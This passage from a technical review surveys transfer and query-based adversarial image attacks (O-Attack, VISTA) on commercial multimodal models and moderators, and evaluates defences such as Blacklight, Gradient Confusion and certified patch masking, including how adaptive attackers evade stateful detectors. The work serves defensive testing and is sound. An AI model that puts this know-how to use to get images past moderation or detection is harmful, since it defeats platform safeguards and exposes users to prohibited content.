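M-Attack, FOA-Attack and O-Attack used the same three CLIP surrogates, and M-Attack-V2 used a fourth. With 1,000 images, sampling error is only about 3 percentage points either way, so chance does not explain O-Attack's lead in the averages. O-Attack leads M-Attack-V2 by 11.6 points and the original M-Attack by 40.9 points.

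O-Attack and M-Attack used the same surrogates but different amounts of computation. O-Attack averages ten crops at each step, while M-Attack uses one. In a test on six of the commercial models, a version of O-Attack without the late layers, captions or random switching had a success rate of 59.8%, compared with 39.7% for M-Attack. Averaging may account for much of that difference. Adding only captions to this version raised its success rate to just 60.7%, but removing them from the complete attack lowered its rate from 81.4% to 64.2%, so captions seem to help mainly in combination with the other changes.

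O-Attack takes about 245 seconds per image on an RTX 4090 graphics card, compared with 284 seconds for FOA-Attack. With three crops per step it takes 86 seconds and averages 71.7% on the six models. Reducing the perturbation budget lowers the six-model average more, from 81.4% at 16/255 to 67.3% at 12/255 and 47.7% at 8/255. Every rate at the two smaller budgets is a whole percentage, which suggests that those tests used only 100 images.

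Nie and colleagues used CKA, the similarity measure that ignores rotations, to choose the late layers. In their tests, some late layers of a CLIP encoder resembled the corresponding layers of two open victim models more closely than the final layers did. This similarity is a reason to try those layers, but they acknowledge that CKA alone cannot establish how a victim will respond. The success rates are better evidence of that response.

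More reasoning did not reliably protect the attacked models. Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% with high effort. If this test also used 100 images, the increase could be due to chance, but there is no sign of a large fall in the success rate. Further reasoning presumably starts from the same misleading features, so the model can reason more carefully and still describe the wrong scene. Nie and colleagues also found that a multimodal model acting as a moderator judged most altered pictures of unsafe content to be safe.

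### Using the victim's answers

In *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (October 2026) proposed VISTA, an attack that uses a model's answers to decide where to change an image. The attacker covers a small square of the image with grey and asks the model three questions. The first asks for a neutral description, the second tests whether the model reports the target object, and the third encourages it to do so. Repeating this for 40 squares and requesting one description of the uncovered image takes 121 queries.

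Each square then gets a score:

$$u = 0.40\,D + 0.25\,C + 0.20\,I + 0.15\,S$$

$D$ measures how much the neutral description changes when the square is covered. $C$ and $I$ measure how strongly the model reports the target in its answers to the other two questions. $S$ measures how far the neutral description moves from the original subject towards the target. With values of 0.3, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, the score is 0.225.

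The attacker uses eight open encoders to compute the direction of the perturbation, and concentrates it where the scores based on the answers are high. A second version puts the questions to Qwen3-VL, an open model running on the attacker's computer, and sends the victim no queries.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested both versions on 100 image pairs with a budget of 16/255. Their success criterion is more lenient than that of Nie and colleagues, so the rates below are not directly comparable with those for O-Attack.

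| Attack | Queries to victim | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M-Attack | 0 | 96% | 81% | 9% | 1.1 |
| FOA-Attack | 0 | 92% | 84% | 20% | 3.2 |
| VISTA with Qwen3-VL's answers | 0 | 93% | 81% | 64% | 6.4 |
| VISTA with the victim's answers | 121 | 97% | 85% | 70% | 9.1 |

On GPT-5 and Gemini, VISTA gained at most one percentage point over the best earlier attack, too little to distinguish from chance with 100 pairs. On Claude its advantage was large. The 95% interval was 60.4% to 78.1% for VISTA with the victim's answers and 13.3% to 28.9% for FOA-Attack.

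Using the victim's own answers instead of Qwen3-VL's added only 4 to 6 points, and the intervals for the two versions overlap on every model. Brau and colleagues also found little benefit from using queries to refine attacks computed on surrogates. The 121 queries are inexpensive, at about 15 to 21 US cents per image.

The comparison on Claude has a more serious problem, because two studies got very different results for the same attacks. Nie and colleagues also ran M-Attack and FOA-Attack on Claude Sonnet 4.6 at 16/255 and measured 42.8% and 50.2%. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured only 9% and 20%, even though their criterion was less strict. At 8/255 the two studies' results are close, with both measuring 4% for M-Attack, and 6% and 5% for FOA-Attack. Sampling error cannot explain the gap at 16/255. The cause could be the surrogates, the image format or the way the service processed the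 images. Until someone finds it, VISTA's advantage on Claude remains uncertain.

It is also unclear how the map of scores could make so much difference. Without it, success on Claude fell from 70% to 19%, but on GPT-5 only from 97% to 91% and on Gemini from 85% to 83%. The squares' scores hardly differed in one photograph that Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy describe as representative, averaging 0.210 with a maximum of 0.246 and a standard deviation of 0.013. A multimodal model can word its answer differently each time, so differences this small might be noise. Asking the same questions twice would show whether the same squares score highest both times.

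### What counts as a success

In both studies, the victim model describes the altered photograph and, separately, the target picture. A language model then scores the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. Nie and colleagues count a score above 0.5 as a success, while Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy require only 0.3. On the scale Nie and colleagues gave the language model, scores from 0.3 to 0.5 mean the descriptions share a general theme but are not highly similar.

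The choice of threshold has a large effect. The following rates are for VISTA with the victim's answers.

| Similarity required | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 97% | 85% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 59% | 31% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 40% | 11% |

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy checked the lenient threshold against human judgements. Three annotators judged 300 answers to images from the version that used Qwen3-VL, without knowing the automatic verdicts. They accepted 77.7% as matching the target, compared with 79.3% for the automatic judge, and agreed with it on 93.7% of answers. Rewording the request for a description changed the success rates by at most three points.

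The lenient threshold therefore seems to fit what people accept as a match, but a match can be loose. Each target also had three keywords. GPT-5's descriptions contained or implied at least one of them for 91% of the VISTA images, at least two for 39% and all three for 22%. M-Attack matched at least two keywords more often than VISTA did, with 63% against 39% on GPT-5 and 55% against 29% on Gemini. An attacker who only needs the model to name the wrong main object will succeed much more often than one who needs it to describe a complete false scene.

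O-Attack's examples show the same mixture. When the original was a motorboat and the target was a group of sheep in a field, many models described sheep inside a truck or trailer, and some mentioned the boat maker's name. Gemini called another altered picture a "surreal, composite image". Under the scoring instructions, the judge should not penalise extra information that does not contradict the target, so a description can count as a success even when it indicates that the picture is odd.

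A careful test also needs controls, which neither study's results for image descriptions include. Unaltered photographs would show how often the judge finds a match by accident, and photographs with random noise of the same strength would show how much damage the noise does by itself. The weak attacks in the O-Attack tests partly make up for the missing controls. One of them, COA, succeeded on an average of only 0.6% of images on the ten commercial models under the same judge, so accidental matches are probably rare and random noise is unlikely to produce a description of one particular target.

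Noise is a bigger concern in tests that count any wrong answer as a success for the attack. Nie and colleagues asked six commercial models questions about photographs, and O-Attack lowered their average accuracy from 60.7% on clean photographs to 16.1%. Without a noise control, it is unclear how much of the drop comes from the attack's false content and how much from poorer image quality. M-Attack, with the same budget, lowered accuracy only to 29.3%, so at least part of O-Attack's effect depends on the pattern it adds to the image.

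### Which products the tests cover

Models in the same family can differ greatly. The "Gemini 3.1" in Nie and colleagues' results is a preview of Flash-Lite, so their 80.9% is not a direct measure of Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their main table lists Grok 4.3, but their list of model identifiers gives Grok 4.1 Fast. At least four of the ten "commercial" models, including Qwen 3.5 and Kimi K2.5, have public weights, although Nie and colleagues reached all ten through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models.

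Zhao and colleagues tested M-Attack and M-Attack-V2 on newer models. M-Attack succeeded on 40% of images and M-Attack-V2 on 60% for GPT-6 Astra, 40% and 61% for GPT-6.1 Sol, and 85% and 97% for Claude Sonnet 5.5. Their headline results do not include Claude Opus 5.5 or Gemini 4, and the O-Attack and VISTA tests cover none of these newer models.

The results show no simple trend towards safer models. M-Attack's success rate on OpenAI models fell from above 90% on GPT-4o to 29.1% on GPT-5.4 and 40% on GPT-6 Astra, but Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy measured 96% on GPT-5. On Anthropic's models, it rose from 9% or 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6, depending on the study, to 85% on Claude Sonnet 5.5. These figures come from different research groups using different images and possibly different judges, so they cannot show whether a particular update made a model more or less robust. To test that, one group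 would have to send the same altered images to successive versions.

Most of these tests use programming interfaces, where researchers can fix the model version. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy also uploaded 100 altered images by hand to the ordinary web pages of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini. They report an overall success rate of 92%, compared with an average of 79% for the same version of VISTA in the main test. They selected the 100 images for this check, which may have raised the rate. Still, the attack evidently works despite whatever resizing and compression the websites apply.

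### From laboratory tests to real abuse

A test on a live product shows that the product can fail, but not that anyone has exploited the failure. Here the researchers chose the pictures, asked a harmless question such as "Describe this image" and lost nothing if the attack failed. A real attacker needs a person or system to act on the false answer, such as a moderation system that publishes the image or an agent that clicks on something in a screenshot.

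Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argued in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2022) that real attackers mostly use simple tactics against machine-learning systems, and that security teams have therefore given adversarial examples a low priority. This fits attackers' incentives, because someone who can get a prohibited picture past a filter by cropping it has no reason to spend time on surrogates. However, the paper predates M-Attack, so it cannot show what attackers have done since the arrival of methods that often work on several commercial products without any queries.

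Computing power is no longer much of an obstacle. O-Attack needs about four minutes on one consumer graphics card, and the code for both O-Attack and M-Attack is public. The attacker still has to know about the method, set it up and have a goal that simpler tricks cannot achieve. If an operator blocks the simple tricks, optimised perturbations become more attractive, so attackers' past behaviour is only a limited guide to what they will do in future.

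The lack of reported abuse is hard to interpret because a successful attack of this kind leaves little trace. The operator receives one ordinary-looking picture and sees, at most, a wrong description. Multimodal models also misdescribe unaltered pictures, and without the original photograph it may be difficult to tell an attack from an ordinary error. A company that does find an attack may not publish it.

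A lack of published reports is stronger evidence that few attacks have succeeded when successful attacks are more likely to be reported. If one successful attack in ten led to a published report, the chance of seeing no reports after 29 successes would be $0.9^{29}$, or about 5%, so a lack of reports would be good evidence that few attacks had succeeded. If only one in 1,000 led to a report, the chance of seeing none would still be 5% after about 3,000 successes. Attacks with obvious public consequences are probably closer to the first case, and pictures that get past a moderator are probably closer to the second.

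Platform operators have better evidence than outsiders. A platform could collect images that its filter passed and users later reported, then have specialists check them for adversarial perturbations. Finding none in a large random sample would put an upper limit on estimates of how common such attacks were on that platform, though the sample would miss altered images that nobody reported.

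## Tests of defences that operators can deploy

An operator can defend a model by making attacks require more queries, accounts or computing time, or by training the model so that fewer adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget. Most defences work against only some attacks. For example, detecting long runs of similar queries doesn't catch an adversarial image made on another model, and training against faint changes gives little protection against a patch.

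| Defence | Attacks it hinders | Cost to honest users | Tests against an attacker who knows about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful defence | Score-based, hard-label | Wrongly rejected images | Several, with some successful attacks |
| Altered scores | Score-based | Less reliable scores | Two generic attacks on the newest method |
| Label-only answers | Score-based | No scores | Hard-label attacks are such a test |
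| Rate limits, account checks | Score-based, hard-label | Delays, effort to sign up | Almost none |
| Adversarial training | All, if the changes are small | Lower accuracy | Many, including white-box attacks |
| Input cleaning | Mainly transfer-based | Lower accuracy, slower answers | Attacks that include the cleaning step often succeed |
| Certified patch defence | One patch of limited size | Lower accuracy, slower answers | A mathematical proof covers every such patch |

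The last column matters because operators cannot rely on secrecy. Fenaux and colleagues calculated how much an operator gains by hiding whether a model is robust. Across 18 combinations of attack and dataset, secrecy lowered the error rate by at most 1.04 percentage points, and in seven of them it made no difference.

### How a stateful defence recognises an attack

*Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (Chen, Carlini and Wagner, 2019) introduced the first stateful defence. Successive attack queries lie close together, so the defence stored a compressed description of each query and measured how close each new one was to its nearest neighbours. The comparison was slow, and the defence cleared its memory after every detection because its designers assumed a ban would end the attack. *Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2020) tested the defence on CIFAR-10, where it flagged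 fewer than 2% of attack queries. Attackers who continued from other accounts still succeeded 78% to 100% of the time.

Blacklight, which appeared at a security conference in 2022, makes the comparison fast enough to keep every query for a day or more. It turns each image into a short fingerprint:

1. It divides every colour value by 50 and rounds down. Values of 120 and 124 both become 2, so most small changes disappear.
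2. It lays the values out in one long row and slides a window of 20 values along it, one value at a time. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values and therefore 3,053 windows.
3. It combines each window with a secret random number and applies a one-way hash function. The result is a long number that reveals nothing about the pixels and changes completely if the window changes at all.
4. It sorts the hashes and keeps the first 50 as the fingerprint.
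5. It compares the fingerprint with those of earlier queries from all accounts, and flags the image if it shares more than 25 hashes with any one of them.

A change to one rounded value affects at most 20 of the 3,053 windows, so the fingerprint keeps on average more than 49 of its 50 hashes. Unrelated photographs rarely share many hashes. The secret number stops the attacker from working out which windows the fingerprint contains.

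Li and colleagues tested Blacklight against five attacks on four datasets, and it detected every run before the attack succeeded. Detection took an average of 2 to 7 queries for four of the attacks. Detecting Boundary Attack, which begins far from the original image, took between 19 and 48. The false-positive rate was below 0.1%, and fingerprints for a million images fit into about 2 gigabytes.

An operator could ban accounts that send flagged queries, but a ban is a severe penalty for an honest user flagged by mistake, and an attacker can open another account. Li and colleagues instead reject the query and leave the account alone. This works only if the defence catches nearly all attack queries, because each one that gets through gives the attacker information. On ImageNet, Blacklight caught between 94.9% and 99.9% of attack queries, and no attack succeeded within 100,000 queries.

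Blacklight was also tested against attackers who knew about it. Some added noise to their queries, or shifted and rotated them, but Blacklight still detected every run that produced an adversarial example. Another attacker stopped at each rejection and resumed after the daily deletion of old fingerprints. With this approach, the fastest attack on CIFAR-10 would have taken 1,092 days. Detection was less reliable for very short attacks. When runs were artificially cut to ten queries, Blacklight detected 91% of HopSkipJump attacks but only 48% of Boundary Attacks.

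### Attackers who adapt

Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) introduced a stronger adaptive attack, OARS, in *Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure Against Black-box Attacks*. Broadly, the attacker uses the defence's rejections to find out how different two queries must be to be accepted, then runs an ordinary attack with queries that differ by at least that much.

*Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* (Lee, Fang and Chang, 2026) repeated the test on 20 images each from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. OARS never succeeded against Blacklight on CIFAR-10. On ImageNet, it succeeded on 35% of images when combined with HopSkipJump and 55% with Boundary Attack. The successful HopSkipJump attacks averaged 23,075 queries. HopSkipJump needs about 20,000 to 24,000 with no defence, so Blacklight hardly increased the number of queries needed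 for those images.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues report that the Blacklight defence detected every run of most competing attacks and 95% of the runs of one. It failed to detect a randomised version of their own hard-label attack, DPAttack, which they designed with Blacklight in mind.

An operator could respond by flagging images even when they are less alike, but honest users also send similar images, such as stills from a fixed security camera. Lee and colleagues therefore add a second test. They first search for similar images with a looser and more random version of the fingerprint, then check the order of the scores. In an attack, each query depends on the previous answers, so the score of the original label tends to drift. Lee and colleagues expect no such pattern in images from honest users.

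They measure this with the Ljung–Box statistic:

$$Q = n(n+2)\sum_{k=1}^{m}\frac{\rho_k^2}{n-k}$$

Here $n$ is the number of similar queries, $\rho_k$ is the correlation between scores $k$ queries apart, and $m$ is the largest gap considered. For example, with 15 queries and only neighbouring scores compared ($m = 1$), a correlation of 0.6 gives $Q \approx 6.6$. A value at least this large would occur by chance about 1% of the time, which is below the 2.5% threshold, so the defence flags the sequence. A correlation of 0.3 gives $Q \approx 1.6$, which would be reached by chance about 20% of the time, so the defence does not flag it.

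The main test mixed attack queries with 5,000 dataset images and 2,000 camera stills. The figures are averages over five attacks on ImageNet.

| Defence | Attack queries detected | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Blacklight, standard settings | 91% | 42% |
| Blacklight, tuned for accuracy | 54% | 0% |
| Two-stage method | 100% | 6% |

The false-positive rate is hard to interpret because the paper defines it in two ways, as the share of honest queries that the defence flags and as the share of flagged queries that are honest. Under the first definition, a service with a million honest images a day and a similar mix would wrongly flag 60,000 of them. In a separate test, the two-stage method flagged none of 300 honest sequences from ImageNet, noisy copies and camera stills, while Blacklight flagged 190.

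There is less evidence on adaptive attackers. Lee and colleagues tested OARS only against the defence's first stage. It succeeded on none of the 20 images per dataset, which is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 14%. They did not test an attacker who tries to disguise the drift in the scores. Scores can also drift in video that is not under attack, for example when a car moves slowly into view. On ImageNet, the method needed about 45 queries to detect an attack, whereas DPAttack needed a median of 39 queries against an undefended ResNet-50, so many attacks could finish before they are detected.

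*Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) takes a related approach, linking similar queries in a graph and using a neural network to classify the pattern of links. The paper reports better robustness than Blacklight, including against adaptive attacks.

All these methods trade missed attacks against false alarms. Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, derive upper bounds on the detection rate and relate them to how the defence compares images. False alarms are a practical problem because attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million honest images in a day and one attack of 1,000 queries. A defence with a false-positive rate of 0.1% that detects 98.3% of attack queries would flag 1,000 honest images and 983 attack queries. Li and colleagues found that lowering the threshold from 25 shared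 hashes to 15 caught more attacks with large changes, but raised the false-positive rate to 0.74%. At that rate, the service would flag 7,400 honest images, more than seven for every attack query.

### Changing the scores

Other defences make the model's answers less useful to an attacker and leave the queries alone. Many add random noise, which an attacker can average out by repeating a query. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) presents the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD), which always gives the same image the same altered scores, so repeating the query does not help.

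A score-based attacker tries to shrink the margin $f$ between the two highest scores. GCD returns different scores with a margin $\tilde f$, and chooses them so that the two margins change in directions that agree as little as possible:

$$\min_{\tilde y}\; \nabla_x f \cdot \nabla_x \tilde f \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde y - \hat y\|_1 \le 0.5$$

Here $\hat y$ is the list of true scores and $\tilde y$ is the list that the service returns. Both lists always have the same top label. Suppose a new square in Square Attack changes the top two true scores from 0.70 and 0.20 to 0.68 and 0.22. The true margin falls from 0.50 to 0.46, so the square helps the attack. If the service returns 0.55 and 0.24 before the change and 0.56 and 0.23 after it, the attacker sees the margin rise from 0.31 to 0.33 and discards the square.

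The GCD defence needs the Jacobian, a table of how much each of the model's outputs changes with each input value. Only the operator can compute it, and doing so adds about 15% to the time per answer. To limit the computation on ImageNet, GCD adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 scores.

Javeri and colleagues allowed each attack 1,000 queries. AAA, a defence from 2022, also alters the scores to mislead the attacker but does not use the Jacobian.

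| Model | Attack | No defence | AAA | GCD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 (CIFAR-10) | Square Attack, $L_\infty$ | 99.4% | 43.4% | 30.7% |
| | Square Attack, $L_2$ | 87.8% | 9.8% | 4.2% |
| | SignHunter | 99.0% | 32.1% | 14.5% |
| | BruSLe | 79.8% | 66.8% | 38.6% |
| ViT-B/16 (ImageNet) | Square Attack, $L_\infty$ | 97.9% | 26.7% | 33.8% |

GCD protected the convolutional network better, while AAA was better on the transformer. Under GCD, successful $L_\infty$ Square Attacks on the ResNet-18 took an average of 11 queries, compared with 112 without a defence. The attack either succeeded with its first few large changes or made almost no further progress.

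The theory explains only part of this. For a small random step, the chance that the attacker misjudges whether it helps is the angle between the true and false gradients divided by 180°. This angle averaged 25° to 28° over runs of Square Attack on CIFAR-10, so the attacker would be wrong about 15% of the time. The paper's other theorem predicts slower gradient estimation when the angle exceeds 90°, but the average angles it reports for individual images are all below that. At 28°, a step along the false gradient still has 88% of the effect of one along the true gradient, yet the success rate of Bandits under an $L_2$ budget fell from 82.7% to 0.9%. One possible reason is that GCD solves a separate optimisation for every image, so the returned scores may jump between neighbouring images, whereas the theory assumes they change smoothly.

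GCD does not change accuracy, because the top label stays the same, but it may change calibration. In a well-calibrated model, answers with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Javeri and colleagues do not report how GCD affects calibration, but they measured how far the scores move. The sum of the absolute changes averaged 0.58 on ImageNet, compared with 0.28 for AAA. GCD's average exceeds its own limit of 0.5, probably because the method rescales the scores and corrects the top label after the optimisation. A total change of 0.58 is enough to lower a confidence of 0.90 to 0.61, so a customer who sends every answer below 0.8 to a human reviewer could have many more to review. The operator can still use the true scores internally.

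The adaptive tests are weak. One attack averages ten answers, which is pointless against a defence without randomness. The other reverses direction when it stops making progress. Against the transformer, the two attacks succeeded on 24.0% and 30.1% of images, while the ordinary $L_\infty$ Square Attack succeeded on 33.8%, so neither can represent a well-informed attacker.

Such an attacker could switch to a hard-label attack, because GCD never changes the top label. Javeri and colleagues did not test GCD against one, but DPAttack fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on 97.5% of images within 1,000 queries at $\epsilon = 0.05$. It would receive the same labels with GCD in place. Under the same limits, the score-based Bandits attack fooled a ResNet-50 defended by GCD on 35.7% of images. The two tests used different images, but the gap is large enough to suggest that GCD mainly pushes attackers towards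 hard-label attacks.

### Labels, rate limits and accounts

An operator can get this effect without any optimisation by returning only labels. This takes information away from honest customers, and it gives limited protection against untargeted attacks, since the best hard-label attack needed only two or three times as many queries as Square Attack. It hinders targeted attacks more, because a starting point with the target label is difficult to find. If customers need some measure of confidence, a rating of "high" or "low" may be enough.

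Fenaux and colleagues state that proper rate limits can counter most query-based attacks, but they did not test this. The effect depends on how many accounts the attacker has. If an attack needs $Q$ queries, each account may send $L$ a day and the attacker is willing to wait $D$ days, the number of accounts required is

$$\frac{Q}{L\,D}$$

If each account is limited to 50 images a day, an average STROKE attack, which uses 796 queries, needs 16 accounts for one day or one account for 16 days. HopSkipJump with 10,000 queries needs 200 accounts for one day. The median DPAttack needs one account for one day, and a limit low enough to stop it would also stop someone uploading 40 holiday photographs.

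Account checks, such as verifying a phone number or payment card, take an honest customer a minute or two, once, whereas an attacker who needs 200 accounts must pass the check 200 times. However, an operator who requires one will lose people who have neither a card nor a number they want to share. Rate limits have to apply to accounts, but fingerprints should cover the whole service. Otherwise an attacker can divide one run among many accounts so that none looks suspicious.

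### Images that arrive finished

None of these controls affects a purely transfer-based attack, which sends one image. The operator has to change the model or the image.

Adversarial training is the best-tested option, but it lowers accuracy on ordinary images. In Fenaux and colleagues' collection, undefended CIFAR-10 models averaged 94.0% accuracy and defended ones 87.7%. On ImageNet, the averages were 75.8% and 71.7%. The two groups contain different models, so the gaps are only a rough measure of how much the training lowers accuracy.

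The loss is worthwhile if attacks are common or costly enough. With the transfer attack VNI-FGSM on CIFAR-10 and the attacker's better choice of surrogate, the error rate was 85.6% for undefended models and 29.5% for defended ones. If $a$ is the share of images that attackers have altered and an error on one of them does $W$ times as much harm as an ordinary error, adversarial training reduces the total harm when

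$$56.1\,W a > 6.3\,(1 - a)$$

If all errors are equally harmful, attackers must account for more than 10% of the images. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as any other error, about 0.11% is enough.

Operators can lose less accuracy by defending only against attacks from the models that attackers are likely to use. *Defending Against Transfer Attacks From Public Models* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) introduced PubDef, which trains a model on adversarial examples from a few public surrogates. On ImageNet it kept 62% accuracy under the strongest transfer attack tested, compared with 36% for the best adversarially trained model. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 78%, two percentage points below an undefended model. The method assumes that attackers rely on public models, but an attacker could train a private surrogate, perhaps with PubDef itself. Attacks from robust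 surrogates transfer better to robust models, which suggests that operators should test this case.

Input cleaning is easier to add because it leaves the model unchanged. A service can compress the image, blur it, add noise or rebuild it with a diffusion model. In tests by Javeri and colleagues, light noise lowered accuracy by 1 point on CIFAR-10 and 0.2 points on ImageNet, but they measured its protection only against attackers who query the model. Stronger cleaning removes more of the perturbation but also loses more of the original image. An attacker who knows that the service cleans its inputs can build a similar step into the surrogate, as PGDTransfer does.

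NIST AI 100-2, the 2025 guide to adversarial machine learning from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, singles out three kinds of mitigation for attacks on a model's inputs: adversarial training, randomised smoothing and formal verification. Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, which yields a guarantee for small changes. Formal verification proves that no change within a set limit alters the answer. According to the guide, adversarial training and randomised smoothing reduce accuracy, and formal verification takes too much computation for large models.

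### Certified defences against patches

Guarantees against small changes don't apply to patches, but an operator can hide a patch with a mask. *PatchCleanser* (Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal, 2021) uses a set of masks chosen so that at least one completely hides a patch of a given size, wherever it lies. The model classifies the image once under each mask. If all the answers agree, that answer is the result. If they disagree, the operator takes each minority answer, keeps the mask that produced it, and adds every mask in turn as a second one. If all the two-mask answers match the minority answer, it becomes the result. If no minority answer passes this test, the majority answer stands.

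The guarantee applies to any image that the model classifies correctly under every pair of masks before an attack. Let $m$ be the mask that hides the patch. With $m$ applied, the attacked image is the same as the clean one, so the model classifies it correctly. The answers under the first masks therefore can't all agree on a wrong label. If a wrong answer is in the minority, adding $m$ as the second mask produces the correct label, so the wrong answer fails the test. If a wrong answer is in the majority, the correct answer under $m$ is in the minority and passes, because it stays correct under every second mask.

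On ImageNet, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly, and its guarantee of a correct classification despite a square patch covering 2% of the picture held for 62.1% of images. The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows everything about the model. With 36 masks, however, each image needs at least 36 classifications instead of one.

The guarantee also depends on the size and number of patches. A larger patch can be too big for any mask to cover fully. STROKE's scattered lines can cover the same 2% of an image without fitting under any single mask, and masks large enough to hide them all would hide most of the picture. A certified defence therefore suits a camera that might see one sticker, but not a service where users submit the whole file.

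### Choosing surrogates for a test

An operator should attack the finished product before relying on any of these defences. Transferred attacks are hard to test because there are too many possible surrogate models to try them all. Cox and Bunzel (2025), in *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks*, propose choosing some surrogates that resemble the product and some that don't, in the hope that the surrogates will have different adversarial examples.

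They measure resemblance with CKA. The tester runs the same images through both networks and records, for each network, how similar its internal response to image $i$ is to its response to image $j$. This gives two tables, $K$ and $L$. After centring them so that every row and column averages zero, the score is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{i,j} L_{ij}^2}}$$

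Two networks score close to 1 if they represent the same pairs of images as similar. Cox and Bunzel suggest treating surrogates that score above about 0.55 as similar and those below about 0.35 as dissimilar. They recommend using more than two surrogates, preferably at least five, including at least one similar and one dissimilar.

The paper contains no experiments. It cites earlier work in which CKA helped predict the success of black-box attacks. It also mentions using a regression to turn test results into an estimate of risk, but does not specify the regression. The thresholds come from convolutional networks, most of which score between 0.32 and 0.57 against one another, so only a few would qualify for either group. It is unclear whether the thresholds suit transformers. Part of the argument that complete testing is impossible relies on a result about a different kind of classifier,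 though the conclusion is surely right.

CKA also does not show whether a surrogate is robust, which matters a great deal when the product is robust too. An attacker cannot compute CKA for a closed product and will probably start with popular public models. Using CKA to choose surrogates is still a sensible way to add variety to a test, but it is a poor basis for a numerical estimate of risk.

A reasonable plan therefore has these steps:

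1. Define success as harm to the service, such as a prohibited picture that appears in public and that people still recognise.
2. Choose at least one surrogate for each combination of similar or dissimilar and standard or robust, then add the public models that an attacker would download first.
3. Fix the limits in advance, for example 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255 for changes to the whole image, 2% of the area for patches, and 100, 1,000 and 10,000 queries.
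4. Attack the complete service with its defences switched on. Include transferred, score-based, hard-label and localised attacks, and give one team a full description of the defences except for secret keys.
5. Send unaltered images and images with random noise of the same strength, to find out how many errors occur without an attack.
6. Save the altered images and send them again after every update. Then repeat the attacks from the start, because an update can block old images and still be open to new ones.

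The number of images limits what a test can establish. If 300 attacks all fail, the true success rate is probably below 1%, but if only 20 are tried and all fail, it could still be 14%.

### An image-moderation service

Suppose a social platform receives a million pictures a day and a classifier removes about 10,000 of them. An attacker with a few dozen accounts wants to publish one prohibited picture. The attacker has no access to the classifier's weights and sees only whether each upload appears. Viewers must be able to recognise the picture, but the change can be visible, so perturbation budgets of 16/255 and visible strokes are both realistic. The platform may suspend an account if the classifier catches its trial uploads.

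The platform already returns only a yes or a no, so GCD would add nothing. The platform can keep the exact scores for its own detectors. A certified patch defence would not suit the platform well because the attacker controls every pixel. The platform probably resizes and compresses uploads, but it should not rely on this for protection, since altered pictures have still worked as attacks after upload to ordinary chatbot websites.

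Fingerprints are useful against repeated trials, but Blacklight's standard rule would fail here because it would flag 4,999 of the posts if 5,000 people shared the same joke. The platform can instead compare each accepted upload with pictures that the classifier has recently removed, and send close matches to a reviewer. Ordinary hard-label attacks produce many removed versions, so there would soon be something to match. If users post a harmless edited version after a tenth of the 10,000 removals, reviewers get 1,000 extra cases a day, or a little over eight hours of work at 30 seconds each. Researchers have tested Blacklight on complete streams of queries but not with this narrower rule, so the platform would have to measure the rule's detection rate and test it against adaptive attackers.

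A limit of 50 uploads a day for new accounts, rising as they age, would slow the longer attacks and affect few established users.

An adversarial picture made on another model may get past the classifier on the first attempt. If adversarial training lowered the classifier's accuracy by 4 points, as the ImageNet averages suggest, it would make about 40,000 more mistakes a day. The platform could instead keep its ordinary classifier for most uploads and run a second, robust model only on the 10,000 pictures spreading fastest. If that model wrongly flagged 5% of them, reviewers would have 500 more cases. Another standard model built on the same public encoders would be a weaker check, since most of O-Attack's altered unsafe pictures also got past a multimodal moderator.

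Before launch, the platform should run the test plan on the two models and the review queue together, and measure the delay before removal. A prohibited picture that the second model catches after 1,000 views has still reached 1,000 people. If this happens often in the test, the platform can lower the number of views that triggers the second check, though this will mean more reviews.
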